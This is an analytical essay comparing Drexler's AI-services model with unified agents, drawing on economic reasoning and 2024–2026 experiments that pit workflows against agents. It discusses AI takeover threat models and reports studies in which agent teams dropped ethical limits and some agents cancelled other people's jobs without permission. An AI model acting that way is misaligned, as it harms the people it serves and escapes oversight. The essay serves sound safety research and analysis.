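The first claim has some intuitive appeal because the parts of one network can pass on everything they have computed, while services that exchange written reports can share only what they put into words. But separate components don't have to communicate in prose. Drexler notes that they can be deeply integrated, even in how they represent information, and still remain distinct.

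Ngo's evidence was that the only general intelligence we know of, humanity, consists of individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Rohin Shah pointed instead to the history of technology, where progress hasn't come from building unified agents. Ngo replied that no past technology had looked like a distributed system able to do every human task either. Shah fairly called this "reference class tennis", since each of them had picked a comparison that suited his view. An animal has to feed itself and survive before it can reproduce, so evolution favoured combining the necessary abilities in one creature, but an AI system doesn't have to meet those requirements.

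Drexler argues that a unified agent would be no simpler than a set of services. A general agent that improves itself must be able to do AI research, and one that can do any job must have the abilities for all of them. It therefore needs the same functions as the full range of services, plus some way of coordinating them. Combining them in a single agent provides "only the illusion of simplicity" and makes the engineering harder, because the developer can no longer test or replace one part at a time.

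Language models have weakened this argument. In 2019 Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler has since conceded that this undercuts the complexity argument "significantly (but not decisively)". In his 2019 driving example, he wanted the driving system to draw on a separate model of human behaviour, because a system that learned only on roads would rarely see a child run after a ball, which is common in playgrounds. A single model trained on text and video from many settings would learn about playgrounds too.

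But a single *model* is different from a single *agent*. The same model can translate a contract for one customer and repair a program for another, with no goal connecting the two jobs. Drexler observes that general models are easy to adapt to particular roles, and that the adapted versions can be cheaper and more reliable. If general training is more efficient, service companies benefit too. For Ngo's claim to hold, uniting the goals must bring a further gain in efficiency, and his example of human evolution doesn't show one.

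Drexler also thinks that pooled learning favours his picture. Self-driving cars can learn from one another's experience, whereas science fiction robots learn from their own, as people do. With N cars, a company gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time and spreads the cost of training over N products. When Drexler was writing, Tesla made roughly 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. If each of those cars drives for an hour a day, the fleet collects in one day what a single car would need about 274 years to collect. A training bill of £50 million comes to £500 per car. If the company fixes each new fault as soon as one car meets it, any particular car has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting it.

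These savings are a strong argument against an agent that learns alone, but not against one that its developer copies. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo expects people to make many copies of even a single general AI to get more work from it, and to connect the copies so they can share what they learn. The copies could then pool their experience just as Drexler's cars do. This leaves only Drexler's case for doing the learning centrally and testing each update before release, which a company can't do if every copy keeps rewriting itself.

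### Who would improve faster?

Ngo's second claim was that an agent with a long-term goal has its own reason to become more intelligent, while services improve only when people tell them to, and people are cautious and slow. Ngo also doubted that a collection of narrow, tightly constrained modules would be anywhere near the best design for improving itself, even if it started faster.

Shah agreed that the difference in motive was a reason to expect faster improvement by agents, but didn't think the effect was huge. Developers in 2019 weren't holding back, because they were confident that their systems weren't dangerous, and they might feel the same about services. Shah saw no strong argument either way on the question of design.

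So far, developers have shown little of the caution Ngo expected. AI companies compete to release better models and use each generation to help build the next, which is the route to improvement that Drexler described. A self-modifying agent might still improve faster, but nobody has compared one with a well-funded company using services. Giving an agent the goal of improving itself also matters less than it first appears, because the agent would still need computing power and experimental results, and competition can already motivate a company to improve its AI.

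### Shared goals and the size of firms

Dai starts by asking why companies don't grow for ever, given that large firms have big advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers. One reason is that coordination gets harder faster than the workforce grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 100 people form 4,950. Employees also have their own aims. They hide mistakes, compete for promotion and spend time looking busy, so firms pay managers and auditors to monitor them.

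In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai imagined a company whose workers are all AI systems with the same goals as the chief executive. Such a company would avoid almost all the costs that come from conflicting aims: monitoring, office politics, expensive ways of proving one's worth, and deals that fall through because one side suspects the other of hiding something. It could then grow far larger than present firms. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy. Some governments might notice this, put all their industries under a single AI and outcompete countries that refused.

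Two monopolies can earn more under a single owner. Suppose only one firm makes a certain engine and only one firm can build it into a boat. Customers would take 100 boats if they were free, and one fewer for every £1,000 added to the price. Production costs nothing. If each firm sets the price that earns it the most, the engine maker charges £50,000 per engine, the boat builder charges £75,000 per boat, and they sell 25 boats and earn £1.875 million between them. A merged firm would charge £50,000 per boat, sell 50 boats and earn £2.5 million, so both the owners and the customers would gain. Dai argues that human firms often can't collect gains like these because the merged company would be too hard to manage.

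A commenter who had worked in large companies told Dai that the main difficulty there was a plan too big and complicated for any one employee to follow, not conflicting aims. AI systems can have the same problem. The Claude agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem lost track of their early work even though they all had the same goal.

Dai answered with the economist Robin Hanson's idea that the giant firm could run each division like a separate company and step in only on the rare occasions when joint action would be beneficial. But divisions of one firm may have no outside competitors, which makes it hard to tell whether a division is doing badly. Separate accounts would help, but they may not record the benefit one division brings to another. Dai remained somewhat unsure, partly because Hanson had said that people with perfectly matching values can still coordinate poorly. Dai also recalled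 that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about predicting the future from theory.

The saving also depends less on agents than it seems to. Dai says that the AI workers don't need explicit goals of their own, so long as they all serve the same person, and services can do that too. A translation service, for example, has no interests of its own, so a firm that runs all its own services doesn't need to give them incentives to cooperate. Conflicting aims come back when the firm buys services from outside, since the seller may have designed them to recommend its other products. Dai's argument is therefore mainly about one large owner against many small ones. It would favour a giant firm that used services over a market of small firms that each had an agent.

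Shared goals can also make mistakes harder to catch. Engineers often ask independent teams for rival designs and have one team look for faults in another's work. Drexler wants AI services to check one another in the same way, which works only if they differ. Copies of one system with the same training and aims are likely to miss the same mistakes. A company that has cut its auditing budget because everyone is loyal will take longer to find them.

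### Five years of running a company

Ngo argued that somebody would have to combine the separate services to handle new tasks, that this would take a broad understanding of the world, and that some tasks might require planning over very long periods. He guessed that Drexler would build this overseer out of bounded services as well, in which case the real issue was how well a system divided this way could compete. Shah said he would make that argument, and agreed that the crux was whether the work could be divided this way.

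*Drexler on AI Risk* acknowledges that it is hard to picture clearly how services would handle an example about cancer. A company is easier to picture. Suppose the owners of a firm that makes heat pumps want it to be as valuable as possible in five years, and they buy every piece of work as a bounded service.

Much of the work is easy to split among specialised services. Payroll, tax returns and the design of a pump to a given specification have clear inputs and results that someone can check, so the owners lose almost nothing by ordering each separately.

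In the first year, the owners order a customer survey about price and running costs. Several customers mention that the neighbours complain about the noise, but the report covers only the questions the owners asked. In the third year, the owners ask for a cheaper pump, and the design service chooses a louder compressor. Both services did what they were asked, but the information about noise was lost because nobody in the first year knew it would be needed in the third.

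Losses like this build up if every task starts from a summary of the one before. If each summary keeps 95% of what will later matter, 36% is left after 20 quarterly handovers. If each keeps 99%, 82% is left. The remedy is to store the original survey answers and let every later service search them. No present model can process five years of company business at once, so a long-running agent would also need notes and much the same archive. It may have a better idea of what to look for because it chose what to write down, but this is a smaller advantage than remembering everything would be.

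Responsibility is harder to preserve across separate services. In the second year, a pricing service has to raise that year's profit. It offers a three-year warranty, and the extra orders bring in £400,000. The firm sells 10,000 pumps that year, and 5% of them later fail at a cost of £1,500 each, so the warranty eventually costs £750,000. By then the pricing task has ended with a good score, and the repair service's only task is to mend the pumps.

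The owners can fix this problem by charging the expected cost of repairs to the pricing task, as accountants already do with warranties. They can do the same for any delayed cost they foresee, but not for one that nobody has thought of, such as the cost of teaching customers to wait for the next discount. How much the split loses depends on how many of these unforeseen connections there are and how much they matter. A firm in a stable trade may have few, while one entering a new market may find that most of its important decisions depend on one another.

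The obvious solution is an overseer that watches all the tasks for such connections and is responsible for the company's value at the end of the five years. Drexler would divide the overseer's work among services too, with one proposing plans, others criticising them and another predicting what the owners would approve. If that works, the company still runs on services, but if it fails and one system must take the whole responsibility, that system is effectively an agent.

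An AI service working as a chief executive for five years would still have an end date. Ngo had asked whether a service would seize extra resources if it saw how they could help with its task. Shah said that it would, but hoped that a short enough time limit would leave it no productive way to use them. That is plausible for a task that ends the same afternoon, but five years is long enough to raise capital, buy competitors and lobby governments, as good chief executives usually do.

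## What happened when workflows and agents were given the same tasks?

Researchers have run many small experiments in which a fixed workflow and an agent, or one agent and a team of them, attempt the same tasks. Most of the tasks take minutes or hours, and a computer can usually grade the results. Nobody has compared services with a single agent at running a company for several years.

All of these agents had bounded tasks, so Drexler could count even the ones that outperformed workflows as services. The experiments measure what a system gains by choosing its own steps without a person approving each one, and they provide almost no evidence about open-ended goals.

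### Repairing software

The longest-running contest uses SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A system receives a report and the project's code, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass.

In 2024 many research groups were building agents for this job. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether agents were needed and built a fixed workflow instead, in which the model never decides what to do next. The model first picks three suspicious files from a list of the project's files. It narrows these down to particular functions and lines, writes 40 candidate repairs, and writes tests meant to reproduce the fault. The workflow then drops the repairs that do worst on the tests and submits the remaining one that the model produced most often.

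With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the workflow repaired 96 of 300 faults (32%) at an average cost of $0.70 per attempt. The best open-source agent, AutoCodeRover-v2, repaired 92 with the same model. SWE-agent repaired 69 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost $1.62 per attempt. Xia and colleagues blamed the way agents worked, because an agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one fault and an early mistake could mislead it for the rest of the job.

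The workflow repaired the most faults of any open system, but an open-source agent called Moatless repaired faults more cheaply. Moatless repaired 74 faults with GPT-4o at $0.14 per attempt. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives about $0.57 per repaired fault for Moatless, $2.19 for the workflow and $7.04 for SWE-agent. The best commercial system repaired more faults than the workflow, 43% of the total, but its makers had not published its code or its costs.

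A year later, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, used workflow training to prepare a model for work as an agent. They trained an open model on separate parts of the job, mainly fixing a bug and writing a test that exposes it. A computer can check each part immediately, whereas an agent may act for dozens of turns before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems checked by engineers, the model scored 60.4% in a workflow, the best workflow result at the time.

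The researchers then trained the model on 5,016 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent, and it scored 48.6% as an agent. This was much lower than the workflow's score, but the workflow had written 40 repairs and 40 tests for each problem, while the agent had one attempt. With one repair and one test, the workflow scored 48.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored about the same both ways, getting 50.8% in a workflow with 40 repairs and 49.0% in one attempt as an agent.

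The agent benefited more from extra attempts. It solved 74.0% of the problems at least once in ten attempts, while the workflow needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. Yang and colleagues concluded that the agent had more potential, although each of its attempts could run to 100 turns and may have used far more compute than one pass through the workflow.

Training on workflows also helped the model learn to work as an agent. After workflow training, it needed about 8 million tokens (word-pieces) of agent recordings to match what the original model achieved with about 400 million. A developer who has trained a model to do the bounded steps well can therefore turn it into an agent with much less agent data.

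By 2026 testers were running the strongest models as agents. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a standard set-up in which the model has a command line and a file editor. The model takes an action, sees the result and continues until it is done. Epoch also tests models inside Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The standard loop is now a simpler program than a workflow, because the model itself works out where to look and when to test. In 2024 supporters of workflows could still recommend them for their simplicity.

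### Why the old benchmark stopped working

Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

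The second reason is that the models had been trained on some of the answers. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of certain problems or their human-written solutions, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and for one of them its reasoning used information from a later release of the software.

Repairs that passed the tests were also not always good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026; a PR is a proposed change), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed AI repairs and would have rejected many that had passed. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later found serious faults in that one too, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

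These problems affect comparisons of two methods that use the same model much less than they affect trends across several generations of models, because both methods face the same faulty tests and the model has memorized the same answers.

### Where fixed workflows still win

Fixed methods do best when the steps are known in advance and rarely change. The clearest case is *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (November 2026), which compares conventional scripted automation with an autonomous agent at processing patient reports through a single healthcare portal. The two were equally reliable, but the script took 16 seconds per patient and cost $0.03 per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost about $0.19.

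At 10,000 reports a year, the agent would cost about $1,570 more. That is roughly what a programmer might charge for two or three days' work, so the agent could still be the better choice if the portal changed often and broke the script each time. The experiment did not fully test this. Even the agent relied on fixed code for the critical steps, such as filtering the records and avoiding duplicates.

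An agent usually costs more than a workflow that uses the same language model, because the agent calls the model more often. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compares a fixed workflow with an agent on tasks that include planning trips and meetings, giving both the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. It concludes that the agent's extra cost, which it calls an "agentic tax", is real.

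But an elaborate workflow can cost more than an agent. In one pair of runs in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), a single agent and a multi-agent workflow both used Claude Opus 5 and finished the same files. The single agent cost about 40% as much as the workflow and took about the same time per file. One pair of runs is weak evidence, though most of the other single-agent runs were cheaper too.

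*When Do Agents Help?* (2026) found a similar ranking of methods in a very different task, matching passages of 452 classical texts to their translations. An agent cost about 1.8 times as much as one direct call to the model but produced fewer defects. Adding an audit of the agent's work raised the cost to about 5.2 times that of the direct call, without a statistically clear improvement. The whole project spent at most $6 on model use, so few users would choose the worse method to save money.

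### What a completed task costs

The price of an attempt can mislead, because customers also pay for the failures. *Claw-Eval* (2026) deals with this by running each task three times and counting it as solved only if the agent succeeds every time. If an attempt costs c and the agent solves a share p of the tasks in this strict sense, then:

cost per reliably solved task = 3c / p

Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.63 per attempt and solved 70.8% of the tasks, which comes to $2.67 per task solved.

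| Model | Cost per attempt | Solved three times out of three | Cost per task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.47 | 68.3% | $2.06 |
| GPT 5.4 | $0.54 | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | $0.11 | 57.1% | $0.58 |

The formula that makes GLM 5 Turbo look like a bargain assumes that an unsolved task costs nothing beyond the attempt. Suppose a person has to do every task that the model can't solve reliably. On 100 tasks, Opus would cost $156 more than GLM for the three rounds of attempts but leave about 14 fewer tasks for the person. Opus would be cheaper overall if each of those tasks took more than about $11 worth of the person's time, which is well under an hour for most professionals.

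The software around the model, which developers call a harness, also affects the price. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes research in which the same model had similar success rates in different harnesses but very different costs. Comparing a workflow with an agent is therefore partly a comparison of the software around the model, and one may simply waste fewer tokens than the other.

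### Did the gap grow as models improved?

The software results suggest that agents improved relative to workflows. A workflow led the open-source systems in 2024, the two methods performed about equally when using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the leading models now work as agents. But the models improved while training and the surrounding software also changed, so it is hard to separate their effects. A clean test would run the same workflow and the same agent with several generations of models, on problems the models had never seen.

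*OOPMAS* (2026) has the closest recent result. It compares AFlow, which searches for one good workflow and then uses it for every question, with its own method, OOPMAS, which writes new agents and a new workflow for each question. With the small model GPT-5-nano, OOPMAS scored 51.0% and the fixed workflow 65.4%, because the model wrote unreliable code. With GPT-5.2, OOPMAS scored 92.4%, about 27 points above the fixed workflow.

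The fixed workflow therefore scored about 65% with both models, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A better-designed workflow would probably have gained more from the stronger model, and the comparison comes from OOPMAS's own developers. OOPMAS also differs from a plain agent because it plans its steps for each question before starting, rather than simply choosing them as it goes. Still, the result fits the simple explanation that letting a model choose the method helps only once the model chooses better than the programmer did.

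On easier work, workflows have little room to beat agents on quality. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) returned to a benchmark of 690 office tasks, of which the best agent of 2024 had completed 43%. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7%. A perfect workflow could beat it by only 2.3 points, or about 16 tasks, so workflows now have to compete mainly on price for work like this. The cost per task varied about a hundredfold between models, which leaves plenty of room for price competition.

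### One agent or several

Developers who choose agents still have to decide whether to use one or divide the work among several. Using several looks more like Drexler's collection of services, at least when each agent has a separate part of the job. The experiments support the previous section's argument that the result would depend on how easily the task can be divided.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one of the largest gains from using a team of agents. A lead agent plans a search, gives parts of it to helpers that work at the same time, and combines their findings. On the company's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 helpers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team split up the companies and found the answers, while the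 single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

The team also used far more computation. Agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams used about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly 4 times as many as one agent. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the team's advantage may have come from using more tokens. Anthropic warned that teams suited only valuable tasks and that most programming had fewer parts that could run in parallel.

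Kim, Liu and their colleagues controlled for this by giving single agents and teams the same limit on total steps. They tested nine models and four team designs on six kinds of task. In the simplest design, agents worked separately and a program joined up their answers. In the other three, a coordinator directed the agents, the agents debated with one another, or both. The table shows how the average score changed compared with a single agent.

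| Task | Score of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 81% better | 57% better |
| Searching the web | 32% | 9% better | 35% worse |
| Office tasks | 63% | 6% better | 11% worse |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 2% better | 19% worse |
| Software repair | 52% | 2% worse | 15% worse |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 39% worse | 70% worse |

Averaged over all the tasks and designs, teams did about as well as single agents (0.3% worse), but the results clearly depended on whether agents could work in parallel. In financial analysis, one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe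 and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and spent its effort sending messages.

Teams were expensive even where they did better. For the same performance, they used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent, depending on the design. Teams with a coordinator used 3.85 times as many on average. If that figure holds for financial analysis and a single agent costs $1 per question, such a team costs $285 more per 100 questions and gets 28 more right, or about $10 for each extra correct answer. An investment bank would pay that, but someone checking a fact for a school essay would not.

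Kim and Liu estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's problems. Their formula explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% figure is rough. Still, it suggests that better models make teams of agents less useful on any given task. The strongest models in the experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well out of date. On WorkBench, one of the six tasks, a single agent now succeeds almost every time. Developers have instead used large teams of agents on very large jobs, such as rewriting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer could check it.

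Larger teams of agents also have overheads. In the web-development projects that *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes, the number of tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose, while total token use kept increasing.

### Who is responsible for the whole?

Dividing a task can also cause problems that the usual scores don't measure. In the heat pump company example, nobody was responsible for costs that fell between two services. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in experiments with simulated consultancies and software teams. Over 12 tasks, these organizations met their business goals better than single agents did, but followed their developer's ethical rules less well. Agents working on a narrow part of the job tended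 to drop ethical limits that applied to the whole.

To find the cause, some of the same researchers then compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, that used the same model (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning AI Teams*). In one task, the agent and the team each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The client wanted the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

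No program could both catch 95% of the sepsis cases and stay within the budget, so the builders had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 or more. A program within the budget could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half the cases.

With the three most capable of the five models tested, programs built by teams caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for the two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, which involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

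The sepsis teams failed mostly because nobody took responsibility for the finished program. They tested it as a whole less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to repair the harm they noticed. Once the researchers accounted for these three differences, the average gap between single agents and teams fell from 24 points to 4. The same habits appeared in the news task but explained less of the gap.

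Asking the agents to review one another's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help. Combining a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the program helped most reliably. This lead resembles the overseer that Ngo expected a collection of services to need, but its job ended when the program was finished. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models and mainly measured how teams balanced safety against cost, so their results don't show that teams build worse software in general.

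In those experiments, every agent worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that each served a different person and had to share a scarce resource with a single coordinator that received everyone's requests. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four settings.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could send one another messages and 7% when they couldn't. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run.

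This gives some support to Dai's claim that AI systems with the same aims would coordinate more easily than systems with different ones. But the coordinator could also see every request, in addition to having a single aim. When a team of four Opus 5 agents had to get software changes approved before a deadline, it achieved 81% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 92%. The team reached 97% after the researchers told the agents which changes mattered most and had a team lead drop the least important one. Opus 5 agents who knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead, which suggests that much of the original loss came from not knowing the priorities, an easier problem to fix.

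The largest improvement came in a simulated clinic whose calendar was already full. An agent had to move someone else's routine appointment so that an urgent patient could be seen in time. Teams of Opus 5 agents managed this in 70.5% of cases and the coordinator in 84.3%. The teams did worse because their agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day. Paliskara and colleagues then gave the teams three rules: never replace a same-day visit with an alternative, act on information even if it comes from another caller, and make the booking before the call ends. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3%. The coordinator wasn't given these rules, so the result doesn't show that separate agents are the better design. But the rules are the kind a programmer would write into a workflow, and the agents did better when they had fewer decisions to make.

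## Could services supply most of the value and leave little reason to build agents?

An agent that chooses its own steps often does a bounded job better than a fixed workflow, but Drexler can count that agent as a service. His case against open-ended agents depends on how much customers would still lack once they could order a service for any task. If they lacked very little, an open-ended agent would be an expensive and risky way to provide the rest.

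### The argument from value

In the 2019 report, Drexler describes two reasons why people think general agents may be unavoidable. One is that AI able to improve itself will almost inevitably turn into an agent. The other is that a general agent would be so valuable that developers could hardly resist building it. Drexler answers the first by pointing out that separate services can speed up AI research without any of them changing itself. His answer to the second is an argument about value:

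1. People value AI systems for the tasks they do, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. Customers care about the range, quality and reliability of the work, and about the time, money and effort it takes to get it.
2. No single task needs every ability. A system that drives cars does not have to write symphonies.
3. Customers will keep wanting new things done, so developers need a general ability to create services.
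4. Creating a service is itself a set of tasks, from finding out what the customer wants to testing the finished system. AI can do these too.
5. Existing services, together with the services that create new ones, can therefore do whatever a customer might have asked a general agent to do.
6. A general agent would add little, and it would be harder to build and to control.

Drexler accepts that curiosity and old ambitions will encourage people to build humanlike agents. But he thinks military and economic competition and the wish to improve people's lives are stronger forces, and that they reward results regardless of what kind of system produces them.

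The first four steps are fairly safe. The inference from the fifth to the sixth is weaker, because services could cover every task but do some of them less well or at higher cost than an agent would. Buses may serve every street in a town, but people there will still buy cars if driving is much quicker. The value that agents would add depends on how much better or cheaper they would be than services.

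The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019), treats Drexler's argument as a claim about how lumpy tasks are. Many firms can each supply a service with little loss if the world's work comes in small lumps, but if an important task comes in one big lump, a single system has to take on all of it. The heat pump company had both kinds of task. Its owners could easily buy payroll separately, but dividing up responsibility for the company's value in five years was much harder.

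### Using the technology for services first

A critic could accept the argument from value but doubt that such a complete set of services will exist before the first general agent. Drexler replies that if developers had technology that could produce a self-improving agent, they could use it to develop services instead, and could do so earlier.

Drexler starts from a familiar catastrophe story, in which an AI system improves itself until it can outwit everyone and seize control. To improve itself, the system must be good at AI development. In the story, it gains that skill before the wider skills needed for a takeover, such as making a workable plan against human opposition. So for a time, developers have a system that is good at building AI but can't yet take over, and they have experience with weaker versions of it. Drexler thinks they would naturally use it for particular development tasks.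 He sees no compelling reason to seal the whole process inside one system that nobody can inspect.

He also expects the search for efficiency to keep the parts focused, leaving them "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument doesn't apply to a goal such as making as much money as possible, because almost any plan might help with that, so very little counts as a distraction.

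AI companies use each generation of models to help build the next, as Drexler predicted. But his argument is about the order of events and gives no minimum time between them. A company whose model can do AI research could give the same model an open-ended goal the next day.

### A rule for deciding whether to build an agent

A simple rule, with invented numbers, illustrates the choice. Let V be the value of full automation and f the share of it that services already supply. D is the cost of building an open-ended agent, and L is the losses the developer expects to bear if the agent causes harm. A developer who only wants to make money builds the agent if:

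(1 − f)V > D + L

The left side is the residual value. Suppose full automation is worth 100 and services supply 95% of that, leaving 5 for an agent to add. If the agent costs 6 to build and the expected losses are 2, the total of 8 exceeds the 5 gained, so the developer doesn't build it. If services help with the engineering and cut the cost of building the agent to 1, the total falls to 3 and the developer builds it.

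Good services therefore reduce the reward for building an agent and the cost of building one. The same services that design engines and check contracts can also write an agent's training code and test its prototypes. The developer breaks even when services supply a share f = 1 − (D + L)/V of the value, which is 92% when the agent costs 6 to build and 97% when it costs 1. Services that make agents cheaper to build must therefore also supply more of the value to keep agents unprofitable.

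| Situation | Value of full automation | Supplied by services | Residual value | Cost plus expected losses | Does the developer build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are hard to build | 100 | 95% | 5 | 6 + 2 | No |
| Services make them easier to build | 100 | 95% | 5 | 1 + 2 | Yes |
| Services also supply more of the value | 100 | 98% | 2 | 1 + 2 | No |
| Automation becomes ten times as valuable | 1,000 | 98% | 20 | 1 + 2 | Yes |

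The last row is a problem for Drexler's argument, because even 2% of a very large economy is a lot of money. But an agent with access to that economy could also do more damage. If the expected losses grew tenfold too, the developer would expect to lose 21 to gain 20, and would again decide against building the agent.

The rule leaves out the sales an agent could take from existing services, which would reward its developer even if the agent added little value. It also describes only one developer. If many companies have the technology, the first to build an agent will be one with unusually low costs or unusual optimism about the risks.

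### Why Drexler still expects agents

People might build agents even if agents have little value. Drexler writes that people will probably build general agents "unless actively prevented". One reason is that superintelligent services would make general agents easier to build, as in the second row of the table. The other is that many people want to achieve artificial general intelligence for its own sake. In a 2023 reassessment of his report, Drexler listed inertia and bragging rights among the poor justifications for taking the risk of building powerful unified agents.

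Such motives add to the reward. In the first row of the table, the agent costs 3 more than it brings in, so a developer would still build it if the prestige were worth more than 3. Drexler's two positions are therefore consistent, but together they are much less reassuring than the argument from value alone. Weak commercial incentives could delay agents and make them rarer, but they wouldn't stop a determined laboratory with money to spare.

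Drexler also sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. He warns that services working closely together might begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed. People might also deliberately build highly adaptive systems with open-ended goals, and he mentions money-maximising systems as a particularly difficult case.

Drexler hopes that services could contain such agents. He argues that no agent would have "superpowers" in a world where everyone else had superintelligent services. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI as having superpowers if it far surpasses everyone else at something like strategy or hacking. The defenders could also have far more computing power, better intelligence and more equipment.

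Preparing those defences takes time. In the discussion under Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Wei Dai asked why there would be any time to prepare. Dai suggested that somebody could connect existing services to make an agent, or hire services to design one, as soon as the services were good enough. The chance to take over before the defences were ready might itself be a motive. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, found Drexler's scenario plausible but thought one of its weakest parts was the assumption that fairly responsible organisations would have comprehensive services well before anyone else could build an equally powerful AI.

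### Which comes first?

In the same discussion, Shah considered what would happen if somebody discovered a single algorithm that could learn to do anything. Developers could then build a general agent without first building a full range of services. Shah predicted that somebody would build such an agent, because it could bring large economic benefits that services were not already providing.

The decision rule gives the same result. Suppose again that an agent costs 6 to build and that expected losses are 2. If the technology arrives when services supply half of the value, the agent adds 50 and the developer builds it. If services already supply 95%, the agent adds only 5, which is less than it costs to build, so the developer doesn't build it.

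An agent built early could also stay in use after agents had stopped being worth building. Once the developer has spent the 6, only the expected losses of 2 count against keeping the agent in use, so it would still be worth running after services had reached 95%, even though nobody would build one then.

Dai also doubted that agents would be much harder to build than services. He suggested that someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, then give the pair internet access. Shah thought Drexler wouldn't call this a general agent, because nobody had trained the whole system towards one long-term goal and people could still read each plan before it was carried out. But Dai was imagining a builder in a hurry, who would drop the readable plans to save time.

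Shah agreed that this was a crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone. He still expected agents to take longer, mainly because the methods of 2019 produced systems that pursued results over a limited period and were bad at explicit reasoning.

Language models have since become good at explicit reasoning, and they can now work through programming jobs that would take a person a day or more. In a 2023 reassessment, Drexler had already concluded that language models might make general agents easier to develop than he had thought, although the world so far looked like one of AI services. He still believed that services had reduced the value of such agents and that people would probably develop them anyway.

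Drexler correctly predicted what kind of AI most people would encounter first. In *Import AI 441*, Jack Clark (2026) credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that the first truly powerful AI would be a collection of steadily improving services rather than an independent agent.

But the services did not arrive as the 2019 report suggested. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay from more than four years later, points out that the report did not discuss foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In the essay's example, automating any task separately costs $1 trillion, so companies would begin with the most profitable tasks and take a long time to reach the rest. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but 100 tasks cost about $1.1 trillion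 instead of $100 trillion. Companies would then go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything.

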